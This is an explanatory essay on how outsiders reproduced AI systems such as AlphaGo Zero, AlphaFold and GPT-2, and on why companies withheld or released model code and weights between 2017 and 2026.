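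This and the details in the paper were almost enough for an outsider to write the program. Two days after the announcement, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto told a Go programming mailing list that he had rebuilt the network but lacked the computing power to train it (*Zero performance*, 2017). His graphics card took 9.3 seconds to choose a move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4 seconds. DeepMind had used 29 million games, and at 200 moves each, one card would take about 1,700 years to play that many. Pascutto asked for someone to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100.

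He hadn't made a mistake. The paper didn't say how many machines had generated the games. Another member of the list passed on a report that it was thousands of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

In an online question session that month, a reader asked whether DeepMind would release AlphaGo's code. David Silver, one of the lead researchers, replied that it was "a prohibitively intricate codebase". Someone else asked whether AlphaGo could solve a famously difficult Go problem that three amateurs were studying together. Silver relayed professional player Fan Hui's opinion that it could, but gave no solution. If DeepMind had released the weights, the amateurs could have tried the problem on AlphaGo themselves.

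Pascutto published a program, Leela Zero, and asked volunteers to lend their computers to train it. Training began with smaller networks, which learn faster. He corrected a small flaw in DeepMind's design that made the edge of the board easier for the network to detect when playing Black than when playing White. By April 2018 Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program.

Facebook had far more computing power. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained their version to superhuman strength in nine days on 2,000 graphics chips, which would take a single chip about 49 years. In his slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian summed up DeepMind's releases as "Impressive Results, No code, No model".

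Facebook's team had to guess several settings that DeepMind's papers left out. One controls how often the search tries unfamiliar moves instead of following up good ones. The search misses good moves if this setting is too low and doesn't look far enough ahead if it is too high. Another setting stops parallel searches from all exploring the same line of play. With a poor value for this setting, the program won only 22% of games against a copy using the team's chosen value. The papers were also unclear about how many recent games AlphaZero, the next program in the series, kept for training. Filling these gaps took time and electricity, but more trial and error than new ideas.

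An early prototype of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and beat Leela Zero 980–18. These were the best-known results of a project about reproducibility, but nobody, including Facebook, could reproduce the prototype, because the team had changed the code while training it. The team trained the final version with a documented procedure, and it won about 60% of its games against the prototype. Facebook released the code, the weights and the records of 20 million training games. The team also used the final version to study the program's weaknesses, such as its trouble with "ladders", a simple pattern that human beginners learn from a few examples.

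The main obstacle to copying AlphaGo Zero was the computing power required, which fell sharply within sixteen months of the paper. *Minigo* (2019) describes another rebuilt system, which could play evenly with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after ten days on 800 TPUs that anyone could rent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo and won more than 60% of its games against it.

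### A chess match on DeepMind's terms

AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

DeepMind had chosen the conditions for AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish. According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had played without the library of opening moves it needed to play its best. He thought AlphaZero would still have won, but by less. Others objected to the difference in hardware. DeepMind had published only ten of the games, so critics had little else to examine.

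A year later, DeepMind (2018) reported a new match of 1,000 games. Stockfish ran on the hardware used in the computer chess championship, and each side had three hours. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Counting draws as half a point, its score fell from 64% to about 57%, roughly as Nakamura had predicted, though several conditions had changed. DeepMind also played matches from common human openings and released many more games, which the site chess24 published.

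The rebuilt versions gave better evidence, because DeepMind had no control over how they were tested. Volunteers adapted Leela Zero to chess and entered it in public tournaments. By February 2019, Leela Chess Zero had reached the final of a leading computer championship and lost to Stockfish by 50½ to 49½ (Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*). This shows that the method produces a chess program about as strong as Stockfish, though it doesn't prove that DeepMind reported its own match fairly.

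By the time DeepMind released a small reimplementation of AlphaZero, the chess community had little need for it. In January 2021, a user replying to Birchfield in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code* said the release lacked many details of the original training and would produce only a weak player. The same user estimated that Leela Chess Zero was already much stronger than AlphaZero had ever been.

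### AlphaFold 2 and the blind contest

DeepMind's protein program became famous through a contest whose conditions DeepMind did not set. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994 the contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has tested whether computers can predict it instead. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have not yet published. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results.

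CASP is a held-out test. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Scientists generally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, had tried for about ten years to work out the shape of one protein from his laboratory's X-ray data. Nobody had solved it, so nobody could have leaked the answer to DeepMind. AlphaFold 2's prediction let him solve it almost at once.

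Before outsiders had seen any code, the contest showed that DeepMind's predictions were accurate, but it couldn't show that the program worked without human help. DeepMind had entered the category that allows such help and had intervened on some proteins. It later reported that an improved version did as well unaided. The contest result also gave biologists no way to predict the shapes of the proteins they were studying.

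David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed RoseTTAFold from the outline of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had presented at the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest, and posted a preprint in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier programs. On 15 July, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper, with code, and *Science* published Baker's. The company had submitted its paper in May, before RoseTTAFold was public, so competition probably did not force DeepMind to release the code, though it may have affected the terms or the timing.

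DeepMind released the weights and the code for running AlphaFold 2, but not the code for training it. An academic-led project, OpenFold, wrote its own training code and matched AlphaFold's accuracy in 2022. Researchers could then retrain the system on different data to study how it learned, which they could not do with DeepMind's release.

### AlphaFold 3 and the protest to *Nature*

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit with DNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no working code. Scientists could use the program through a website for non-commercial work, at first for only ten predictions a day. The site accepted only a limited list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug candidate.

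DeepMind said it had to balance access for scientists against the commercial work of Isomorphic Labs, its AI drug-discovery sister company. More than a thousand people signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that the paper did not meet the journal's standards. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code but did not receive it.

*Nature* replied in an editorial that its policy on sharing code allows exceptions. Companies fund most of the world's research but never submit much of it to journals, and *Nature* wanted to keep publishing what they were willing to submit. It also mentioned possible risks to biosecurity. The first argument has some force, since a paper with a full description is much more useful than a press release, as AlphaGo Zero had shown. But readers trust a result more if it appears in *Nature* because they assume that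 reviewers could check it properly, and reviewers who can't run a program can check little more than its description. The biosecurity argument would be more persuasive if DeepMind had not also had an obvious commercial reason to withhold the code.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the program for academic use within six months, and it did so that November. Anyone could download the code, but only academic researchers could request the weights, and only for non-commercial purposes.

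Several groups had already rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from the paper. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which did about as well as AlphaFold 3 on a standard test of predicting where small molecules attach to proteins. In November a team at MIT released Boltz-1 and allowed commercial as well as academic use. Each group had to pay for its own training run.

### How long the head start lasted

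| System | Announced | Comparable system from outsiders | Developer's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious's CAPTCHA solver | October 2013 | By April 2014, with a different method | October 2017, for digits only |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | April 2018 (ELF OpenGo prototype) | Only a small reimplementation of AlphaZero, by January 2021 |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | June 2021 (RoseTTAFold, less accurate) | July 2021, without training code |
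| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | September 2024 (Chai-1) | November 2024, with restricted weights |

Outsiders took four to seven months to rebuild each system, whether or not the developer had published a full description. These are famous results, so they attracted talented people with a lot of computing power, and a less exciting result might wait years for someone to rebuild it. Anyone who needed a copy they could afford to run or were legally allowed to use also waited much longer. But withholding the code clearly did not give these companies a lasting monopoly. If any of the systems had been dangerous, secrecy about the code would have given the rest of the world about half a year to prepare.

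A company can also extend its lead by withholding the paper. In April 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers needed more approvals, and those about generative AI that it considered strategically important faced a six-month delay. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing anything like the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which Google had described openly in 2017. DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

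If rivals need about six months to copy a published result, a six-month delay roughly doubles the company's lead. Other researchers still get the result, but later. More worryingly, the same report alleged that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors. If a company compares its model with a rival's on ten tests, loses five and publishes only the five it won, outsiders could replicate every published result and still get the wrong idea about how the models compare.

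DeepMind continued to announce some systems without code. In May 2025 it described AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write programs and improve them step by step. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the well-known method from 1969. DeepMind published the procedure, so mathematicians can check the algebra without access to AlphaEvolve. But the procedure doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it or how much the researchers helped. Within weeks, a programmer had released an open-source imitation called OpenEvolve, which let other people try the approach on their own problems.

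## GPT-2's staged release and the move to paid access, 2019 to 2022

DeepMind mostly gave practical or commercial reasons for keeping its code private, but OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the model in steps and looked for signs of harm. It kept the weights of a much stronger model private in 2020 and charged for access.

### What OpenAI held back

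GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. By adding that word and predicting again, it can produce whole paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had approved. The full version had about 1.5 billion weights, also called parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story that was fluent but inconsistent, giving the unicorns a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next.

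According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it took a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse and spam automatically. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

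OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It knew some other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped to give people time to discuss the risks before anyone did. In May it adopted a staged release plan, and Synced (2019) reported the last step on 5 November.

| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Average credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
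|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not tested |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions under legal agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what these partners and OpenAI's own staff found.

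### Did readers believe it?

The credibility scores come from two studies by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. In the earlier study, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the three or four most readable results out of every twenty. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible. Around 75% found the two larger versions' stories credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

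Someone running a small propaganda campaign could pick out the best stories in the same way, but a spammer producing thousands could not. Kreps and McCain therefore removed the human editor from their second study. They used 300 stories from each of the three larger versions. Every story continued the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

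The full model scored 0.19 points more than the 774-million-parameter version, or about 0.06 points on each four-point question, which was not a statistically significant difference. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. But the full model scored 0.84 points more than the 355-million-parameter version, and a developer that compares each release only with the previous one can miss the total change.

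The study was a reasonable way to compare the versions on one kind of story. It gave no score for a human-written article on the same scale, so it couldn't show how close 6.91 was to real journalism. It also didn't test whether the stories changed anyone's opinion. None of the readers said they thought a machine had written their story, but nobody had asked them. Many noticed problems. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained mistakes away because the story seemed plausible overall.

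### Could software catch it?

OpenAI's simplest detector of GPT-2's output classified texts by the words and pairs of words they contained. When half the texts were real and half were generated, it correctly classified 88% of them in tests with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% with the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI built from another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% with the largest version.

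These figures depend on how the user runs GPT-2. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the user can have the program pick from all the words or only the 40 most likely. Detectors trained only on text made from the 40 most likely words did no better than guessing on text made from all of them. OpenAI largely fixed this by training the detector on text from a more varied method. But someone trying to avoid detection can also train GPT-2 further. After OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its weaker detectors fell from about 84% to 76%.

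Even a detector that is 95% accurate is not accurate enough for removing machine-written posts from a website. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that correctly classified 95% of both machine and human posts would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but also 49,500 posts by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven flagged posts would be human-written.

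A detector may be more useful for judging accounts than single posts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another of OpenAI's partners, tried a detector that missed most of the text from GPT-2 models they had trained further but almost never flagged human writing. They argued that if it flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, that is good reason to suspect a language model is writing them.

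### Looking for misuse

OpenAI watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the February announcement had started these discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have prompted some of them.

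OpenAI acknowledged that the search for misuse could find careless amateurs but not a government or a competent criminal group. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI did not release the full model publicly until November 2019, so the lack of visible misuse was mainly evidence about the smaller versions.

The Middlebury researchers tested what a determined extremist could do with GPT-2 by training copies of it on four collections of extremist writing, including jihadist and white supremacist texts. Each copy produced propaganda that mostly stayed close to the ideology of its training texts. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that extremists would bother with it or that they were short of propaganda written by people.

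### The critics

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine learning researcher, wrote on his blog that GPT-2 was good work, but a normal next step that dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two. He therefore thought withholding it achieved nothing. He accepted that OpenAI's staff might be genuinely worried, but said the organisation had a history of publicising immature work by playing up its relevance to safety.

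OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they all published at the same time. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Headlines then described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives said they had not meant this. They were unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous and were more concerned about text generators in general.

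Hugh Zhang argued in *The Gradient* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 was the wrong defence. He expected fake text to become less dangerous once people knew about it, just as people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where knowing about the danger doesn't protect anyone from fallout. If he was right, the alarming headlines about GPT-2 may have protected the public more than withholding the weights did. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected to the comparison with Photoshop because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

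Zhang also worried that withholding models would slow research and make claims harder to check. He thought that people would believe OpenAI's results only because it had released so much code before, and that other laboratories might copy its secrecy without having earned the same trust. He suggested that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. OpenAI never committed to one, though it did eventually release the model.

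### Two students and $50,000

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000. They adapted code from GROVER, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news.

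OpenAI said little in its paper about how it had cleaned its training data, so the students collected their own set of web pages from Reddit links. They tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. Their model predicted the words of most test texts about as well as GPT-2 did. They argued that releasing it would help people build detectors, and that withholding a model did little to keep it secret if two students could copy it.

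They also released their training data, OpenWebText, whereas OpenAI had published only a sample of its own. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes new interest in the dataset after chatbots became popular.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he reported that his copy was weaker than the original. A published description therefore didn't guarantee an equally capable copy, but OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

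OpenAI's secrecy thus delayed public access to a similar model by about six months. The delay mostly affected people without the skill or money to train their own, the same group OpenAI had found discussing misuse but making no progress towards it. A government could have built a copy. The delay probably did little to prevent misuse of GPT-2 itself, though OpenAI could not have known in February how little amateurs would do with the model.

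### Practice for stronger systems

OpenAI's better defence was that it was practising for models that might really be dangerous. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI finished its schedule to give the field a "test case" of staged release. Some developers had already copied its caution. The GROVER team released its models gradually, and the company AI21 published only a small version of its text generator.

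The practice exposed several problems. Every agreement with a partner required long negotiations, and each new partner made a leak more likely. Laboratories rarely told each other about unpublished work, so OpenAI often couldn't find out how close others were to copying GPT-2. OpenAI also chose its own testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that testers could publish unflattering findings without worrying about losing it.

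OpenAI did not use staged release for the weights of its next model, GPT-3. It still limited access and watched for misuse, but it did not go on to release the weights publicly. It did release the weights of some other systems, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. In April 2025 its chief operating officer announced plans for an open language model, "our first since GPT-2", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). If GPT-2's staged release was practice for deciding when to release stronger language models, OpenAI did not apply it for about six years.

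A withheld capability also gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so staged release can give people time to prepare for it but can't keep it rare. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

### Renting out GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI offered the model through an API to customers it approved, who could use it for a new task by including a few examples in their prompt.

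OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that most small organisations could not have run them anyway. And an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live. It was most wary of programs that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred those that limited length or topic, or had a person check the output. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for spam, harassment or deception.

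An API also gives the developer much better evidence about misuse than reading forums does. OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse had often taken different forms from those it feared most. It had prepared for political disinformation, but also found people promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI (2024) later described working with Microsoft to stop government-backed hackers from using its newer models. If the hackers had been able to download the weights, they could have run the models on their own computers without OpenAI knowing. But hackers who lose access to one model may find another, and outsiders cannot count the misuse that OpenAI misses.

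GPT-3 was much harder to study than GPT-2. Researchers could not examine its weights, and OpenAI said it was constantly upgrading the models, which made experiments hard to repeat. Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, which started with a very limited number of researchers. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomed research on the models' weaknesses but reserved the right to take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse.

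### EleutherAI and the OPT logbook

A month after the API opened, Leahy and other volunteers founded EleutherAI, a group that organised on the chat service Discord to build an open alternative to GPT-3. Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private a year earlier, but the group now argued that safety researchers needed large models whose internals they could study, and that the companies and governments most able to do harm could already train their own.

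| Model | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |

EleutherAI also published its training data, a collection called the Pile, so outsiders could search it for test questions that the models might have memorised. But its volunteers depended on companies for computing power. The Google programme that had helped the Brown students also supported GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

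Researchers outside OpenAI did not get the weights of an English-language model of GPT-3's size until Meta released OPT-175B, two years after the GPT-3 paper, whereas others had copied GPT-2 in six months. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers described their models in similar ways, so the longer delay probably had more to do with the cost of training than with anything OpenAI kept secret. A developer whose model costs millions of dollars to train can keep a long lead even if it publishes the method.

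Meta let people download smaller OPT models freely, but asked them to apply for the largest. It also published the training code and a logbook of more than 100 pages, in which engineers on call day and night recorded broken chips, stalled programs and abandoned runs as they happened. A typical paper describes the settings that worked and leaves out most of these failures.

Meta trained the model on 992 graphics chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. At other times the model's prediction errors, which should gradually shrink during training, suddenly grew. The engineers then restarted from an earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments to the weights. At one point they switched to a different method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

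Someone who followed only a cleaned-up list of settings might fail to reproduce OPT, a problem Facebook's own team had encountered when rebuilding AlphaGo Zero. OPT's logbook made the model much easier to learn from, mostly for groups that could afford hundreds of chips. It was of almost no use to spammers, who would want the finished model.

### When money and safety agree

In July 2019, when Microsoft became its partner, OpenAI said that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license anything if doing so went against its mission. In June 2020, OpenAI launched an API, its first commercial product.

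In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could access the underlying code, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*. Elon Musk called the deal "the opposite of open". Sharing a risky model with one partner is safer than giving it to everyone, but a company that only wanted to sell the model for more would do the same.

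OpenAI had no language product to protect when it withheld GPT-2, so its stated fear of misuse was easier to believe, though the publicity may have helped it raise money. Keeping GPT-3's weights private served both safety and revenue, so choices that cost OpenAI money are better evidence of its motives. For example, OpenAI turned away some customers whose programs seemed risky, which suggests that it took misuse seriously, but a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

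A private email shows that OpenAI also considered the commercial uses of openness. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or another rival did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Two years earlier, OpenAI had said it felt "inherently safer" to keep such models behind an API. Altman's email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage.

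## Who released model weights, and why, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI did not release the small model that Altman had proposed to its board in October 2022. Meta announced one of its own in February 2023, and by late 2026 companies in China and the United States were giving away models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The companies' commercial interests explain much of what they released and when.

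### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial use, as it had with its largest OPT model. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size, so the leak gave hobbyists a capable model they could run themselves. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions.

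In July 2023 Meta let businesses use the next version, Llama 2, for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still had to ask permission, a rule that affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. Meta also barred anyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a competing model. The Open Source Initiative objected that a model with such restrictions was not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* (2024).

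The French start-up Mistral released its first model that September under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such limits. The following February, it kept its stronger Mistral Large closed and sold access to it. Meta continued to release its best models. Fortune (2024) reported that the Llama 3 models, released in 2024, had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy.

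| Model | Announced | Main terms for using the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, non-commercial |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Free for business, except for the very largest companies |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Like Llama 2, but people may train other models on its output |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT, another open-source licence |
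| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Large companies that sell access need a further agreement |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | The same, plus a list of forbidden uses |

### What Meta hoped to gain

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in a July 2024 essay why Meta released Llama's weights. A major reason was that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He hoped Llama would become the industry standard, and thought this would happen only if Meta released open models "generation after generation". If most developers build on Llama, chip makers have a reason to make their chips run it well, and Meta benefits from that work without paying for it.

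He also said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review noted in 2024 that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud-computing service for offering its models cheaply. Open weights allowed those companies to run Llama for their own customers.

Lambert lists another motive, which economists call commoditising a complement. A company gains when the things people use alongside its product become cheaper. Meta sells advertising, so if cheap AI helps a small shop make ten ads instead of one, the shop may spend more on Facebook advertising. Meta could therefore gain from a price war among AI companies that would hurt OpenAI.

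Openness also attracts engineers. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that it helped Meta recruit because people want to work on systems that many others will use. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in an interview that July that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He also said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage. He saw DeepSeek's team as its lasting advantage, so he thought the company lost little by publishing. Sutskever had also argued privately in 2016 that openness was useful for hiring, though Liang did not describe openness as a temporary policy.

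### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025 and described the model's training in detail. R1 writes out a long series of reasoning steps before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September 2024. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users and said little about how it had trained the model.

DeepSeek began with V3, a model it had already trained to predict text, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Suppose four are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. The method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.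 It then adjusts the weights to make the answers with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek first used this method without showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1. DeepSeek also described methods that had failed, which companies seldom do, and released six smaller models trained on R1's output. The next month it published some of the software it used to train and run its models efficiently.

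In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper after eight outside experts reviewed it. R1 appears to have been the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. That excludes the almost $6 million spent on training V3, and neither figure includes the earlier research and failed experiments.

DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or its full training code. When the reviewers asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek denied having copied those models' reasoning, but said that V3's training data came from the web and could include text written by other AI models. Without the data, the reviewers could not verify this. They could judge whether the method made sense, but not whether something DeepSeek had left unreported explained part of R1's success.

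Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported that a small model trained with R1's method had learned to check its own work on a number puzzle, for less than $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. The Berkeley experiment suggests that the method does teach models to reason, but it can't show that DeepSeek's account of R1 was complete.

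### OpenAI returns and China takes the lead

When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Because the weights were public, other companies could offer R1 too. Eleven days after the release, Altman wrote in an online question session that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's top priority.

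In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open-weight model it had promised that April. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". He also presented the model as an American alternative built on democratic values. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. OpenAI could therefore compete with free Chinese models without giving away its main product.

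It lost the lead in open models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its rival Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a month later. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, if two new American models had not just come out, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one by October.

China's leaders support releasing model weights. At a conference in Shanghai in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to release weights. A foreign bank that will not send its records to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers.

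A developer that releases its weights for free may still raise the price of its own service. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list price for an open model. Moonshot has another way to earn money from its free model K3, whose licence includes a revenue threshold. Lambert says such thresholds let a developer demand a share of what other companies make by selling access.

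American start-ups also saw a market among customers who wanted more control. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) said that companies can train such a model on their private data and choose where to run it, but that Thinking Machines might not release the weights of its later models.

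### Meta's changes of policy

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In April 2024 he told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed so much that doing so would be irresponsible. In *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay Meta published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might release less as it approached superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything.

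When an analyst asked about it on a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg replied that his thinking had not particularly changed and that he expected Meta to remain a leader in open models. But besides safety, he mentioned that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, so sharing them might be "primarily helping competitors", according to Meta's transcript (2025). This was a change of emphasis from his 2024 essay, which had argued that releasing a model gives away little because the competition is so close.

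In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* (2026) described it as the company's first AI model without open weights. The Decoder reported that in July Meta began selling developers access to an improved version at very low prices. Zuckerberg complained that other companies' pricing was "very extreme" and had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Meta can subsidise its AI with advertising revenue. Meta was therefore trying to push down its rivals' prices without releasing any weights, and selling access had become part of its business after all.

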